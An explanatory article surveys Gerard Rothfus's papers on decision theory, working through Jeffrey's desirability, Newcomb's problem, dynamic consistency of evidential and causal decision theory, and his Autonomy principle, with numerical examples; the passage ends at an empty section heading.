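# Gerard Rothfus's papers on preference, rational choice and decision theory

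## The papers and the theory of choice they start from

Gerard Rothfus is a philosopher working on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, and on formal epistemology, the mathematical study of belief and evidence. He earned his doctorate at the University of California, Irvine, in 2020 under Simon Huttegger, then worked at the University of Konstanz on Wolfgang Spohn's project on the foundations of decision and game theory. The University of North Carolina appointed him a teaching assistant professor in August 2022. He is now an assistant professor of philosophy, politics and economics at Texas Christian University in Fort Worth, according to the university's profile *From Happiness to Democracy*.

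Most of Rothfus's papers are about choices made in a series. A person settles on a plan, carries out part of it, learns something and has to choose again. Rothfus asks whether someone who applies the same theory of rational choice at every step will still approve of the plan that ranked best at the start. The two dominant theories are evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). EDT is the view that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. CDT is the view that one should choose the act expected to bring about the best results, leaving aside what the act merely indicates. The philosopher Arif Ahmed has argued that CDT is inconsistent over time, and several of the papers respond to his argument.

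PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, carries the publication record. With the dissertation added, it runs:

- Review of Richard Pettigrew's *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, by Marxen and Rothfus, *Philosophy of Science*, 2018
- "The Logic of Planning", doctoral dissertation, University of California, Irvine, 2020
- "Dynamic Consistency in the Logic of Decision", *Philosophical Studies*, 2020
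- "Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice", with Simon Huttegger, *Synthese*, 2021
- "A Plan-Based Causal Decision Theory", *Analysis*, 2022
- "Evidence, Causality, and Sequential Choice", *Theory and Decision*, 2024
- "A Causal Modeler's Guide to Double Effect Reasoning", *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, 2025 (first published July 2024)
- "Deference and Decision", *Theory and Decision*, forthcoming

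The review of Pettigrew's work, written with Chad Marxen, is somewhat less related to the other papers. According to UC Irvine's notice of a 2015 talk, Pettigrew aims to find a new kind of argument for the norms that govern degrees of belief, including the axioms of probability and the Bayesian rule for learning from evidence. The paper on double effect applies causal models to ethics. The remaining papers grow out of the dissertation, in which Rothfus observed that decision theorists had spent some forty years using arguments about series of choices to defend the standard Bayesian principles. They had worked almost entirely within theories modelled on Leonard Savage's and had relatively neglected Richard Jeffrey's more general framework.

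### Jeffrey's desirability

Jeffrey set out that framework in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Its agents have preferences over propositions, which are anything that can be true or false, such as that it rains tomorrow, that a bank fails, or that the agent takes an umbrella. If the preferences meet certain consistency conditions, a probability function P and a desirability function V represent them. V measures how good it would be to learn that a proposition is true, and the more preferred of two propositions always has the higher V.

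One rule ties the two functions together. For any propositions X and Y that cannot both be true, and to which the agent gives some probability,

V(X ∨ Y) = w × V(X) + (1 − w) × V(Y),

where "X ∨ Y" means that X or Y is true, and the weight w is P(X | X ∨ Y), the probability of X given that one of them is. Since X and Y cannot both be true, the remaining weight, 1 − w, is the probability of Y given the same news. The desirability of a proposition is thus an average over the ways it could be true, and more probable ways count for more.

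Suppose a researcher is waiting to hear about a grant. Full funding has desirability 100 and probability 0.1; partial funding has desirability 40 and probability 0.3. A colleague reports that the researcher has won something but does not know how much. The probability of full funding is now 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, and that of partial funding is 0.75, so the news has desirability 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 40 = 55. If the funder usually paid in full when it paid at all, so that the two probabilities were 0.75 and 0.25, the same news would have desirability 85, even though the desirability of each award would be unchanged. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of an "or" statement depends on what the statement is evidence for, and this causes much of the trouble that Rothfus finds in the theory when choices come in sequence.

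Desirabilities also change when the agent learns something. In the version that Huttegger and Rothfus adopt from the philosopher Richard Bradley, the desirability of a proposition x after learning S is V(x ∧ S) − V(S), where "∧" means "and". Subtracting V(S) removes the value of news the agent already has. Once the researcher in the original case has heard the colleague's report, full funding has desirability 100 − 55 = 45 and partial funding 40 − 55 = −15. Full funding would now be a pleasant surprise and partial funding a mild disappointment. Full funding still ranks above partial funding, because learning S subtracts the same amount from the desirability of every proposition that entails S.

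Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) instead divides the world into states, which are the ways things might be for all the agent knows; outcomes, which are what the agent cares about; and acts, which assign an outcome to each state. The agent assigns probabilities to states, and the agent's basic preferences are among acts. To find an act's expected utility, one multiplies the utility of its outcome in each state by the probability of that state and adds the results. The probability of a state is the same whichever act is being evaluated.

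An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows why that last assumption needs care. A student decides not to study for an exam because she reasons that studying is wasted effort if she is going to pass anyway, and also if she is going to fail anyway. Suppose passing is worth 100, failing is worth 0, and the effort of studying subtracts 10. If the probability of passing is fixed at 0.6, studying has an expected value of 50 and not studying 60, and the difference is 10 at any other fixed probability. Her mistake is to ignore that studying raises the chance of passing. A follower of Savage has to redescribe the states so that they don't depend on the act, for instance as facts about how hard the exam is.

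Jeffrey's theory needs no such repair. "She studies" is a proposition like any other, and it can be true in two ways: she studies and passes, or she studies and fails. The averaging rule then gives

V(study) = P(pass | study)V(study ∧ pass) + P(fail | study)V(study ∧ fail).

If the probability of passing is 0.9 with studying and 0.4 without it, studying is worth 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80, and not studying is worth 40. Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* counts the ability to handle acts and states that depend on one another as Jeffrey's improvement on Savage. Jeffrey also wanted to do this without any notion of cause, and according to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, these two aims motivated Jeffrey's original system.

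### Newcomb's problem and the two theories

Jeffrey turned the ranking of propositions into a theory of choice by identifying each option with the proposition that the agent takes it, and holding that a rational agent takes the option with the highest desirability. This is the standard form of EDT. The conditional probabilities in the formula reflect any correlation between act and state, whether or not the act influences the state. In the exam case, the act does influence the state it is correlated with. The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which the act is correlated with the state but doesn't influence it, and Robert Nozick brought it to philosophers' attention in 1969.

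An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. The agent knows that a reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted the agent would take both.

| What the predictor expected | Agent takes only the opaque box | Agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
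| One box, so the opaque box is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two boxes, so the opaque box is empty | $0 | $1,000 |

Let the predictor be right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and let desirability go by dollars. On EDT, the values are:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box. Taking one box has the higher value whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

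A causal decision theorist starts from the fact that the money is already in the box or not, and nothing the agent does now can change that. The agent's probability p that the million is there is therefore the same for both options. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever p is. David Lewis's general formula works the same way. The agent lists the hypotheses about how the things she cares about depend causally on her acts, then averages the act's value across them, weighting each by its unconditional probability.

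Both sides accept the arithmetic and agree that a person who takes one box should expect to walk away richer. They disagree about whether that expectation is a reason to act. Nancy Cartwright, as reported in BSPS's *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, puts the causal side by saying that taking one box gives the agent evidence of being rich but is an ineffective strategy for getting rich. Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up richer. Causal theorists answer that the set-up rewards irrationality, and that each one-boxer would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

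The predictor is imaginary, but realistic cases can have the same structure. Suppose a medical condition causes both a pleasant habit and a later illness, while the habit itself does no harm. Giving up the habit would be good news about one's health but would not improve it. A Prisoner's Dilemma between two people who think alike has the same form, since each player's cooperation is a sign of the other's but does not cause it.

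In the dissertation Rothfus sided with CDT on these cases, but neither his interest in Jeffrey's V nor the importance of his results depends on that verdict. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who gave the two theories their familiar form in 1978, kept V as a measure of news value and added a separate quantity, U, to measure how well an act serves the agent's goals. Many causal decision theorists likewise reject V as a guide to action but accept it as the right account of how welcome news is. Huttegger and Rothfus argue that these judgments should also hold steady over time, so someone who finds plan A better news than plan B one day and reverses the judgment the next without good cause has made a mistake on either theory.

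### Trees, plans and dynamic consistency

Newcomb's problem involves a single choice. In *Dynamic Decision Theory*, Steele contrasts such "static" models with dynamic ones, which depict a series of choices over time. The relation between the two is controversial. Decision theorists draw a dynamic model as a decision tree, which branches from one starting point, or node, to its end points. The agent chooses at some nodes and learns a fact about the world at others, which Huttegger and Rothfus call natural nodes. Each node has a proposition stating what the agent knows on arriving there.

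A walker's day out can illustrate the decision tree in Huttegger and Rothfus's example. In the morning the walker either stays at home or drives to the hills. If she drives, she finds out on arrival whether it is raining. In either weather, she then takes the ridge path or the valley path. The tree has one choice node at the start, one natural node (the weather) and two further choice nodes, one for each kind of weather.

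A plan specifies what to do at every choice the agent could reach by following it. The walker has five plans. Suppose that staying at home is worth 5 to her, the ridge is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, the valley is worth 6 if it stays dry and 4 if it rains, and the probability of rain is 0.4. Her choices and plans give her no evidence about the weather, so EDT and CDT assign the same values.

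| Plan | Value in the morning |
|---|---|
| Stay at home | 5 |
| Drive; ridge in either weather | 6 |
| Drive; valley in either weather | 5.2 |
| Drive; ridge if dry, valley if wet | 7.6 |
| Drive; valley if dry, ridge if wet | 3.6 |

"Stay at home" is a complete plan even though it includes no choice between the paths, because someone who follows it never has to make one. A strategy in game theory, by contrast, fixes a move at every choice node, including those that the player's own earlier moves rule out. The walker would have eight strategies in that sense.

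Dynamic consistency is the requirement that a plan judged acceptable at the start still be judged acceptable at every later point it leads to. Huttegger and Rothfus state it exactly. Write Π(T, n) for the set of plans available at node n of tree T, D for the function that picks out the plans the agent finds acceptable from such a set, and p(n) for what remains of plan p at n. The agent is dynamically consistent in T just in case, for all nodes a and b where a comes before b on some branch:

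if p ∈ D(Π(T, a)) and p makes arrival at b possible, then p(b) ∈ D(Π(T, b)).

An agent who meets this condition in every tree is dynamically consistent without qualification. A theory of choice is dynamically consistent if conforming to it guarantees that an agent is dynamically consistent.

In the morning, only one of the walker's plans is acceptable, the one worth 7.6. If she arrives in the rain, the rest of that plan is "take the valley", which she still finds acceptable because the valley is then worth 4 and the ridge 0. If she arrives in dry weather, she still prefers the ridge. So she is dynamically consistent in this tree. She would not be if seeing the ridge in the rain made her prefer it. The condition applies to her judgment at each node, not only to the path she takes, so she would also violate it if she rejected the plan halfway and later accepted it again.

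The requirement is that acceptable plans stay acceptable, but a plan that the agent rejected at the start may become acceptable later. Huttegger and Rothfus leave room for this because some preferences are incomplete, meaning that neither of two options is better, yet they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) has a suitable example. Kay ranks a seven-day beach holiday above a six-day one but can't rank either against a two-month painting course. Suppose she must choose between booking the seven days now and waiting for a later choice between the six days and the course. At the start, the plan of waiting and then taking six days is unacceptable because seven days are on offer. If she waits, the seven days are no longer available, and the six days are not worse than the course, so the plan she rejected has become acceptable, which the requirement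 allows.

Impatience is a familiar source of inconsistency. In the same encyclopedia entry's description, someone plans to save for retirement but, each time a payment falls due, prefers to spend the money on a small indulgence. The reversals that concern Rothfus can occur without impatience. In the paper with Huttegger, the agent's probabilities and desirabilities change only as new information comes in, by the rule of subtraction given earlier, so any reversal has to come from the theory of choice or from how one assigns a value to a plan. Assigning that value is not straightforward in Jeffrey's theory, because V ranks propositions and a plan such as "ridge if dry, valley if wet" has to become a proposition before it can have a desirability. This is why Rothfus and Huttegger turn to Bradley's work on conditionals.

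## Plans as conditional statements

A plan such as "ridge if dry, valley if wet" has an "if" in it for everything the agent might learn. Huttegger and Rothfus use this to turn plans into propositions, working backwards from the end of the tree. At an end point, the plan is just the proposition that the agent has arrived there. At a choice node, it is an "and" statement: the agent makes a certain move and follows a certain plan afterwards. At a natural node, where the agent is about to learn which of S₁, S₂ and so on is true, a plan has the form

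(S₁ → π₁) ∧ (S₂ → π₂) ∧ …,

where π₁ is what she will do if she learns S₁, and likewise for the rest. The arrow is the planning conditional. The definition leaves open what kind of "if" the arrow stands for, and the dynamic consistency of EDT depends on the answer.

### The material conditional

The simplest candidate is the material conditional of elementary logic, which is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. On this reading, "A if E, B if not" is true if E holds and the agent does A, or if E does not hold and she does B, and false otherwise. The plan is then an "or" statement listing its possible outcomes, and Jeffrey's averaging rule gives that statement a desirability.

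Rothfus examined this proposal in "Dynamic Consistency in the Logic of Decision" (2020). Ahmed had presented CDT's dynamic inconsistency as a reason to prefer EDT. Rothfus replied that Jeffrey's theory, the main version of EDT, has "a mixed record of its own" (abstract, PhilPeople). He showed that an agent who always maximises desirability can be dynamically inconsistent if plans are material conditionals.

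An invented case illustrates the problem. An agent is about to learn whether E is true. If it is, she will choose between A and C, and if not, between B and D. Her values and her probabilities at the start are as follows.

| What happens | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| E, and she picks A | 0 | 0.05 |
| E, and she picks C | 1 | 0.45 |
| Not-E, and she picks B | 10 | 0.45 |
| Not-E, and she picks D | 11 | 0.05 |

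C is better than A, and D is better than B, so "C if E, D if not" ought to be the best plan, but the averaging rule ranks it last. For instance, the "or" statement for "A if E, B if not" has desirability (0.05 × 0 + 0.45 × 10)/0.5 = 9.

| Plan | Probability of not-E, given the "or" statement | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| A if E, B if not | 0.9 | 9 |
| A if E, D if not | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| C if E, B if not | 0.5 | 5.5 |
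| C if E, D if not | 0.1 | 2 |

The agent at first favours the plan "A if E, B if not". If she then learns E, she prefers C to A, and if she learns not-E, she prefers D to B. She will therefore want to abandon the plan whatever she learns.

The middle column shows why the plan scored so well. The agent thinks it unlikely that she would pick A after E, so if she learned that either "E and A" or "not-E and B" was the case, she would be fairly sure it was "not-E and B". The plan is therefore evidence of not-E, which is much better news than E. But following the plan does nothing to bring not-E about, and it leaves her 1 worse off in either event.

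The inconsistency doesn't depend on this agent expecting to choose badly after not-E, as she does here because she thinks she will probably pick B. Suppose instead that she gives A and B a probability of 0.01 each, and C and D 0.49 each. "A if E, D if not" now comes first with 10.78, against 6 for "C if E, D if not". After learning E, she would still abandon the first plan for C. The winning "or" statement is even stronger evidence of not-E than before, because she is now almost certain not to pick A after E.

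The 2020 paper also shows that EDT is dynamically consistent within a restricted class of problems. In the example, the inconsistency arose because the plans differed as evidence about E, which suggests what the restriction must rule out. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), an online essay that draws on Rothfus's dissertation, states a suitable condition, which is that the probability of an event must not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. When this holds, the weights in Jeffrey's average are the same for every plan. Replacing any part of a plan with something better then always raises the average, so the best plan overall is also the best at each later point. The essay does not credit the condition to Rothfus, but his restriction is probably this one or close to it. As an example of a problem that violates the condition, the essay cites Sequential Transparent Newcomb,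 which Skyrms and Rothfus devised, and refers readers to the 2020 paper for it.

In transparent versions of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees whether the million is there before she chooses. Before she looks, she would be glad to learn that she will leave the $1,000 if she finds the million, because the predictor rewards people who would do that. Once she sees the million, leaving the $1,000 no longer gives her evidence about whether it is there, and it costs her $1,000, so by EDT she should now take both boxes. In the talk *Evidence, Causality, and Sequential Choice*, Rothfus (2018) had already used an example of Skyrms's to argue that evidentialists do little better than causalists on dynamic consistency.

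### Reading plans as indicative

"Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice" (2021) offers evidentialists a way to avoid this result by reading the arrow differently. Richard Bradley had extended Jeffrey's theory with conditionals whose truth does not depend only on whether their parts are true. Some are indicative ("if it rained, the path is wet") and some counterfactual ("if it had rained, the path would be wet"). Huttegger and Rothfus argue that plans are indicative conditionals.

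Their example is a person with very low self-esteem who wonders what to do if a prestigious law firm offers her a job. She is confident that it won't. If she learned of an offer, she would conclude that the job was less grand than she had thought and not worth taking. She therefore prefers "if they offer it, I decline" to "if they offer it, I accept". When she imagines counterfactually that the firm offers her the job, she keeps her present high opinion of it and prefers to accept. The indicative preference, to decline, is the relevant one, because a plan has to guide her once the offer has arrived, and by then she will have revised her opinion of the job.

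A further reason concerns parts of the tree that the agent could reach only by departing from her plan. If plans covered these parts too, she might reach one by mistake, and the mistake could teach her something about herself that gave her good reason to rank the plans differently. Huttegger and Rothfus limit their claim to the "ifs" inside a plan, and allow that CDT may be right to judge a whole plan by what would happen if the agent carried it out.

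Their proof that EDT is consistent on the indicative reading starts with a lemma from the 2020 paper, that making a choice never reverses the ranking of the plans that include it. Suppose two plans begin with the move m, one continuing with π and the other with ρ. Before the move, their desirabilities are V(m ∧ π) and V(m ∧ ρ). Making the move subtracts V(m) from both, so their order is unchanged. This holds however one reads the arrow, and it means a reversal can occur only when the agent learns something new from nature.

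To deal with new information, Huttegger and Rothfus take two conditions from Bradley. The *Indicative Property* is that, for any propositions α, β and γ,

V(α → β) ≥ V(α → γ) if and only if V(α ∧ β) ≥ V(α ∧ γ).

To evaluate "if α, then β", in other words, one supposes that α is in fact true and asks how good β would then be. *Additivity* applies when exactly one of α₁, α₂ and so on must be true:

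V((α₁ → β₁) ∧ (α₂ → β₂) ∧ …) = V(α₁ → β₁) + V(α₂ → β₂) + ….

The idea is that each conditional concerns only the case where its own "if" part is true, so the agent can evaluate the conditionals separately and add up the results.

Suppose a plan has the highest desirability at a natural node, where the agent is about to learn which of S₁, S₂ and so on is true.

1. By Additivity, the plan's desirability is the sum of the desirabilities of its conditionals.
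2. Each conditional Sᵢ → πᵢ must therefore be at least as good as any alternative with the same "if" part. Otherwise the agent could swap in the better one and have a better plan.
3. By the Indicative Property, Sᵢ ∧ πᵢ is then at least as good as Sᵢ combined with any other available continuation.
4. When the agent learns Sᵢ, she subtracts V(Sᵢ) from all of these, which leaves their order unchanged. So πᵢ is still the best continuation.

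Together with the lemma, this shows that a best plan remains best at every point it leads to. Huttegger and Rothfus note that neither condition is enough alone.

In the invented case, C is better than A given E, so "if E, C" ranks above "if E, A" by the Indicative Property. "If not-E, D" ranks above "if not-E, B" for the same reason. By Additivity, "C if E, D if not" is the best plan and "A if E, B if not" is the worst, and the agent has no reason to change her mind later. The two conditions don't fix the exact values. One valuation that satisfies them gives what happens after E and after not-E a weight of 0.5 each, whatever the plan. The best plan then has a value of 6, the two mixed plans 5.5 and the worst plan 5.

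In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the repair has a more controversial effect. Given that the million is there, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and leaving the $1,000 yields $1,000,000. The Indicative Property therefore requires the agent to rank "if the million is there, take both" above "if the million is there, leave the $1,000" even before she looks. She is dynamically consistent because she plans to take both from the start, but a reliable predictor will probably have left her without the million. Many evidentialists would consider the plan to leave the $1,000 better news because it is a sign that the million is there. Valuing plans that way violates the Indicative Property. The theorem shows how an evidentialist can be consistent, but it gives her no independent reason to value plans as the Indicative Property requires. Huttegger and Rothfus allow that there may be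 good reasons for other readings of the arrow.

They also prove a partial converse. An agent is *preferentially stable* if, whenever she ranks one plan at least as high as another and reaches a later point that both allow, she still ranks the rest of the first plan at least as high as the rest of the second. Suppose she violates the left-to-right half of the Indicative Property: she ranks "if α, β" at least as high as "if α, γ", but prefers α ∧ γ to α ∧ β. She faces a tree in which she learns whether α is true and, if it is, can choose β or γ. At the start she ranks the plan for β at least as high as the plan for γ. When she learns α, she subtracts V(α) from the values of both options and prefers γ, so she is not preferentially stable.

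In support of preference stability, Huttegger and Rothfus argue that someone who fails to carry out her best plan should carry out her second-best rather than her third-best. But preference stability is too strong if it applies to every pair of plans. The walker ranks "ridge in either weather" at 6 and "valley in either weather" at 5.2, but if she arrives in the rain, she rightly prefers the valley. The ridge plan was better overall only because of what it offered in dry weather. The proof of the converse needs the condition only for pairs of plans that differ solely in what the agent does after learning α, and for those pairs it is reasonable.

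### Does rationality require dynamic consistency?

All this matters most if dynamically inconsistent agents are irrational. The usual argument that they are is that inconsistency exposes them to sure losses. Suppose someone prefers plan A to plan B but foresees that she will change her mind before completing either. She may be willing to pay a fee to commit herself to A, which she could have had for free if her preferences were steadier. The "money pump" is a related argument. In a version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each improvement. After three trades he has the type of computer he started with and $97 of his original $100.

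A referee for the 2021 paper objected that inconsistency need not do harm, because an agent might lose her preference for the best plan halfway through, regain it in time and still carry out the plan. Huttegger and Rothfus answer in a footnote that she is open to criticism by her own standards at the halfway point, because she is not following the plan she then thinks best. They see no reason to give her initial attitudes special authority. If the first part of the decision tree were removed, the halfway point would be the start of a new problem, and she would fail to carry out the plan she thought best at the start of that problem.

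But if no stage has authority over the others, it is less clear why the stages have to agree. In *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2013) denies that they do. In a case he adapts from Derek Parfit, a left-wing Russian nobleman of 20 knows that he will be right-wing by middle age. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of a later inheritance to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. At each age he wants to make the donation open to him, but he would rather make neither donation than both, since they cancel out. Hedden argues that rationality governs the decisions a person can make at a given time, and the nobleman never decides on both donations at once. If he could bind his older self, he should do so. If he can't, his two selves are like the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who do badly together although neither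 need be irrational.

This rests on the view that Hedden calls time-slice rationality. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* defines it as the view that there are fundamental requirements on a person's attitudes at each time, but none on how those attitudes fit together across time. DiGiovanni has recently defended it in *Against dynamic consistency*, using the transparent Newcomb problem. The later self, who can see the million, decides only what to do now, and nothing she does can change how likely it is that the money is there. DiGiovanni answers the objection that rational people carry out their intentions by arguing that usually nothing relevant has changed between forming an intention and acting on it, whereas here the agent has new information. He accepts that the earlier self could reasonably bind the later one, but merely intending to leave the $1,000 does not bind her.

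These arguments do not count equally against every kind of inconsistency. The nobleman's values change, whereas Huttegger and Rothfus consider agents whose preferences change only because they learn something. In the invented case with E, even a believer in time-slice rationality could criticize the agent at the outset. The plan she ranks highest leaves her worse off than an available alternative whatever she learns, and adopting it does not affect what she will learn. The transparent Newcomb problem supports Hedden's side better, because an evidentialist can defend each of the conflicting judgments by the information she has when she makes it. Huttegger and Rothfus add that readers who don't regard consistency as a requirement may still have a practical reason to want it, since it would avoid the losses.

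### Incomplete and risk-sensitive preferences

Huttegger and Rothfus use a one-way definition of consistency. Under a two-way definition, Kay would count as inconsistent for finding the six-day holiday acceptable once the seven-day one is gone, but under theirs she does not. They think it is more important that a rational agent be able to avoid inferior plans than that she be certain to avoid them.

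The philosopher John Broome's version of the biblical story of Abraham shows what this leniency allows. God tells Abraham to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him. Suppose that Abraham can't rank obeying God against saving Isaac, because the two are so different in value. He may then reasonably set out, and reasonably turn back at the foot of the mountain. The one-way definition permits both steps, even though turning back is worse than never having set out, because the journey has already damaged Isaac's trust.

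Some philosophers take such results to show that incomplete preferences are themselves irrational. Gustafsson (2022) argues that money pumps can support every axiom of expected utility theory, including completeness, the requirement that an agent be able to rank any two options. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* instead proposes keeping incomplete preferences and adding a rule against choosing a currently acceptable plan that was earlier worse than another available plan. This rule would stop Abraham from turning back at the foot of the mountain.

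In his dissertation, Rothfus defended the similarly lenient principle that a rational agent's own attitudes never prevent her from carrying out the plan that was best at the start. He argued that some risk-sensitive preferences are problematic in a way that incomplete ones are not. Bradley and Stefánsson point out in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that much of the debate about dynamic inconsistency has concerned such risk-sensitive preferences.

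A pattern of choice made famous by the economist Maurice Allais illustrates the contrast. Someone has an 11% chance of being able to choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Otherwise she gets nothing. Beforehand, she prefers planning to gamble, which gives her a 10% chance of $5 million, to planning to take the certain million, which gives her an 11% chance of $1 million. But if she gets to choose, she prefers the certain million, and this later preference prevents her from carrying out the plan she thought best. Kay's preferences don't prevent her from carrying out her plan, because if she waits, intending to take the painting course, the course is still acceptable when the time comes.

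## Causal decision theory when choices come in sequence

Making a choice can reverse how a follower of CDT, or causalist, ranks the plans that include it, but this never happens to someone who maximises desirability. Arif Ahmed based his charge of inconsistency on this possibility in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). In his examples, the agent learns nothing between her choices except which option she has just taken.

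### Ahmed's insurance case

One of the examples adds a bet to Newcomb's problem. The philosopher Jack Spencer gives a version with simple numbers in *An argument against causal decision theory*. The agent may take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box holding $10. A reliable predictor put $50 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, or a $50 debt, which she must repay, if it predicted that she would take both. Before looking inside, she must also bet on whether the predictor was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. She knows all this from the outset.

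Suppose she starts out thinking the $50 and the debt equally likely, and considers the predictor 90% reliable whichever option she takes.

| Plan | Result if the box holds $50 | Result if it holds the debt | CDT's value at the start | Value after her first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, bet the predictor was right | $75 | −$125 | −25 | 55 |
| One box, bet it was wrong | $25 | $25 | 25 | 25 |
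| Both boxes, bet it was right | −$15 | −$15 | −15 | −15 |
| Both boxes, bet it was wrong | $135 | −$65 | 35 | −45 |

At the start, the causalist's best plan is to take both boxes and bet that the predictor was wrong. No plan can affect what is in the opaque box, so she uses the same probabilities to evaluate all four plans. Once she has taken both boxes, her choice is evidence that the predictor expected it. Keeping to her planned bet is now worth −45, and changing it is worth −15. She changes it and loses $15 for certain, although taking one box and betting that the predictor was wrong would have guaranteed her a gain of $25. She does no better if she knows from the start that she will end up betting that the predictor was right, because she then compares −25 for one box with −15 for both and still takes both.

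The inconsistency arises for any starting probabilities. Whatever the box holds, the plan in the last row pays $60 more than the plan in the first, and the plan in the second row pays $40 more than the plan in the third. The best plan at the start therefore always includes a bet against the predictor, which the causalist will not want to make later. An evidentialist uses the values in the last column from the beginning, so she plans to take one box and bet on the predictor, and she follows that plan.

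Spencer criticizes CDT but doesn't think this case refutes it. He treats the agent at the two stages as two players whose payoffs are in the last two columns. Whatever the other does, the earlier player does better by taking both boxes and the later player does better by betting on the predictor. They are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Spencer thinks each choice is rational even though the two together are bad. Hedden defended the Russian nobleman in the same way, but here both players want the same money for the same person and differ only in the probabilities they assign.

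In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Wolfgang Schwarz defends a version of causal decision theory on which the causalist need not lose. He argues that she may choose an option only if it still has the highest causal value once she believes she will take it. If several options pass this test, she should choose the one that is worth most when she believes she will take it. Suppose she settles on one box and knows that she will then bet on the predictor. She becomes 90% confident of the $50, so taking one box is worth 55 and taking both is worth −15, and she has no reason to reconsider. Taking both boxes also passes the test, but is worth only −15 when she believes she will do so. She should therefore take one box, and she avoids the sure loss.

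The plan the agent would choose in advance can still differ from the choices she makes one at a time. In Schwarz's own version, the transparent box is empty, the opaque box holds $100 or nothing, and the agent may let a coin decide how many boxes to take. The predictor foresees her choices perfectly but not the coin. If she had to choose a whole plan at once, the only plan to pass the test would be to toss the coin and bet that the predictor was wrong, with an expected gain of $75. Choosing step by step, she takes one box, bets that the predictor was right and gains $125. Being able to commit to a plan would make her poorer, because the predictor would then probably have left her a worse box.

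A case devised by Dmitri Gallow is harder to answer. The agent picks box A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next in the cycle A, B, C, A. The predictor has put nothing in the box it expects her to end up with, $100 in the next one and a $100 debt in the one before. Suppose she picks A. If she expects to keep it, she should think that B contains $100 and is worth the fee. If she expects to exchange it, she should think that A contains the debt and B is empty, so losing $60 is better than keeping A. CDT therefore recommends paying in either case, and she ends up with an empty box. An evidentialist keeps the first box and breaks even. Schwarz replies in *More troublesome sequential choices* that the set-up favours evidentialists, as Newcomb's problem does, because the predictor fills the boxes differently for them. But he accepts that every plan the causalist could reasonably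 follow at the start includes not exchanging, and that she rejects this option after her first choice. So Ahmed's charge doesn't depend on giving the agent ill-considered probabilities at the start.

### Autonomy

In all these cases, the agent's act gives her evidence about something it does not cause. Rothfus argued in his dissertation that a fully rational agent would not be in this position. His principle of *Autonomy* requires her to take the evidential import of her acts to match their causal import.

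Lewis's formula for CDT shows why this would bring the two theories together. If k ranges over his hypotheses about what depends causally on the agent's acts, the causal and evidential values of an act a are

U(a) = Σ P(k) V(a ∧ k) and V(a) = Σ P(k | a) V(a ∧ k).

The two values differ only in their weights. If doing a is no evidence about which hypothesis is true, P(k | a) equals P(k), and the values are the same. In the insurance case, an agent who satisfied Autonomy would take both boxes and still think the $50 and the debt equally likely. Continuing with her plan would still be worth 35 and changing the bet would be worth −15, so she would have no reason to depart from the plan.

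Rothfus proved that Autonomy is sufficient for causalists to be dynamically consistent. Building on Ahmed's work, he also gave a method for turning causalist violations of Autonomy into dynamic inconsistencies. The insurance case suggests how. When the agent evaluates the plan of taking both boxes, she thinks the probability that the predictor was right about her is 0.5. After taking them, she thinks it is 0.9. The bets break even at 0.75, so she plans to make one bet and then prefers the other.

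Rothfus sided with causal decision theory on Newcomb's problem, but concluded that fully rational causalists behave exactly as Jeffrey's theory recommends. He called this perhaps the most surprising result of taking dynamic consistency seriously in Jeffrey's framework.

Newcomb's problem remains a problem only for agents who are less than fully rational. If an agent satisfies Autonomy, the million is equally likely to be there whether she takes one box or both, so CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes and gaining the extra $1,000. EDT recommends taking one box only if the agent violates Autonomy.

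This is a demanding requirement, because she has to treat her own choice as an exception even if she has watched the predictor succeed with a thousand people. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, agrees with Ahmed that requirements of this kind are implausible and unmotivated. The best argument Ahmed found for one concerns a gambling addict deciding whether to gamble. The addict's record is evidence that he will give in, but it is not a reason to do so. If "what will I do?" and "what should I do?" are the same question for someone deliberating, the record ought to bear on neither. Schwarz answers that they are different questions, since a person who doubts his own rationality can expect to do what he thinks he shouldn't.

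Rothfus supports Autonomy by appealing to dynamic consistency, so his argument doesn't depend on equating the two questions. But it does assume that rationality requires such consistency, which is contested. On his argument, one should also hold a particular belief about a predictor because other beliefs would make one's plans unstable, which is a strange reason for setting aside a track record. Someone who trusts the record can accept the theorem and conclude that a causalist with reasonable beliefs will sometimes be dynamically inconsistent.

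In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, Wolfgang Spohn also keeps to CDT but reaches the opposite conclusion about Newcomb's problem. He argues that a causalist can rationally take one box, using models that represent how an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause her acts.

### Spencer's two rooms

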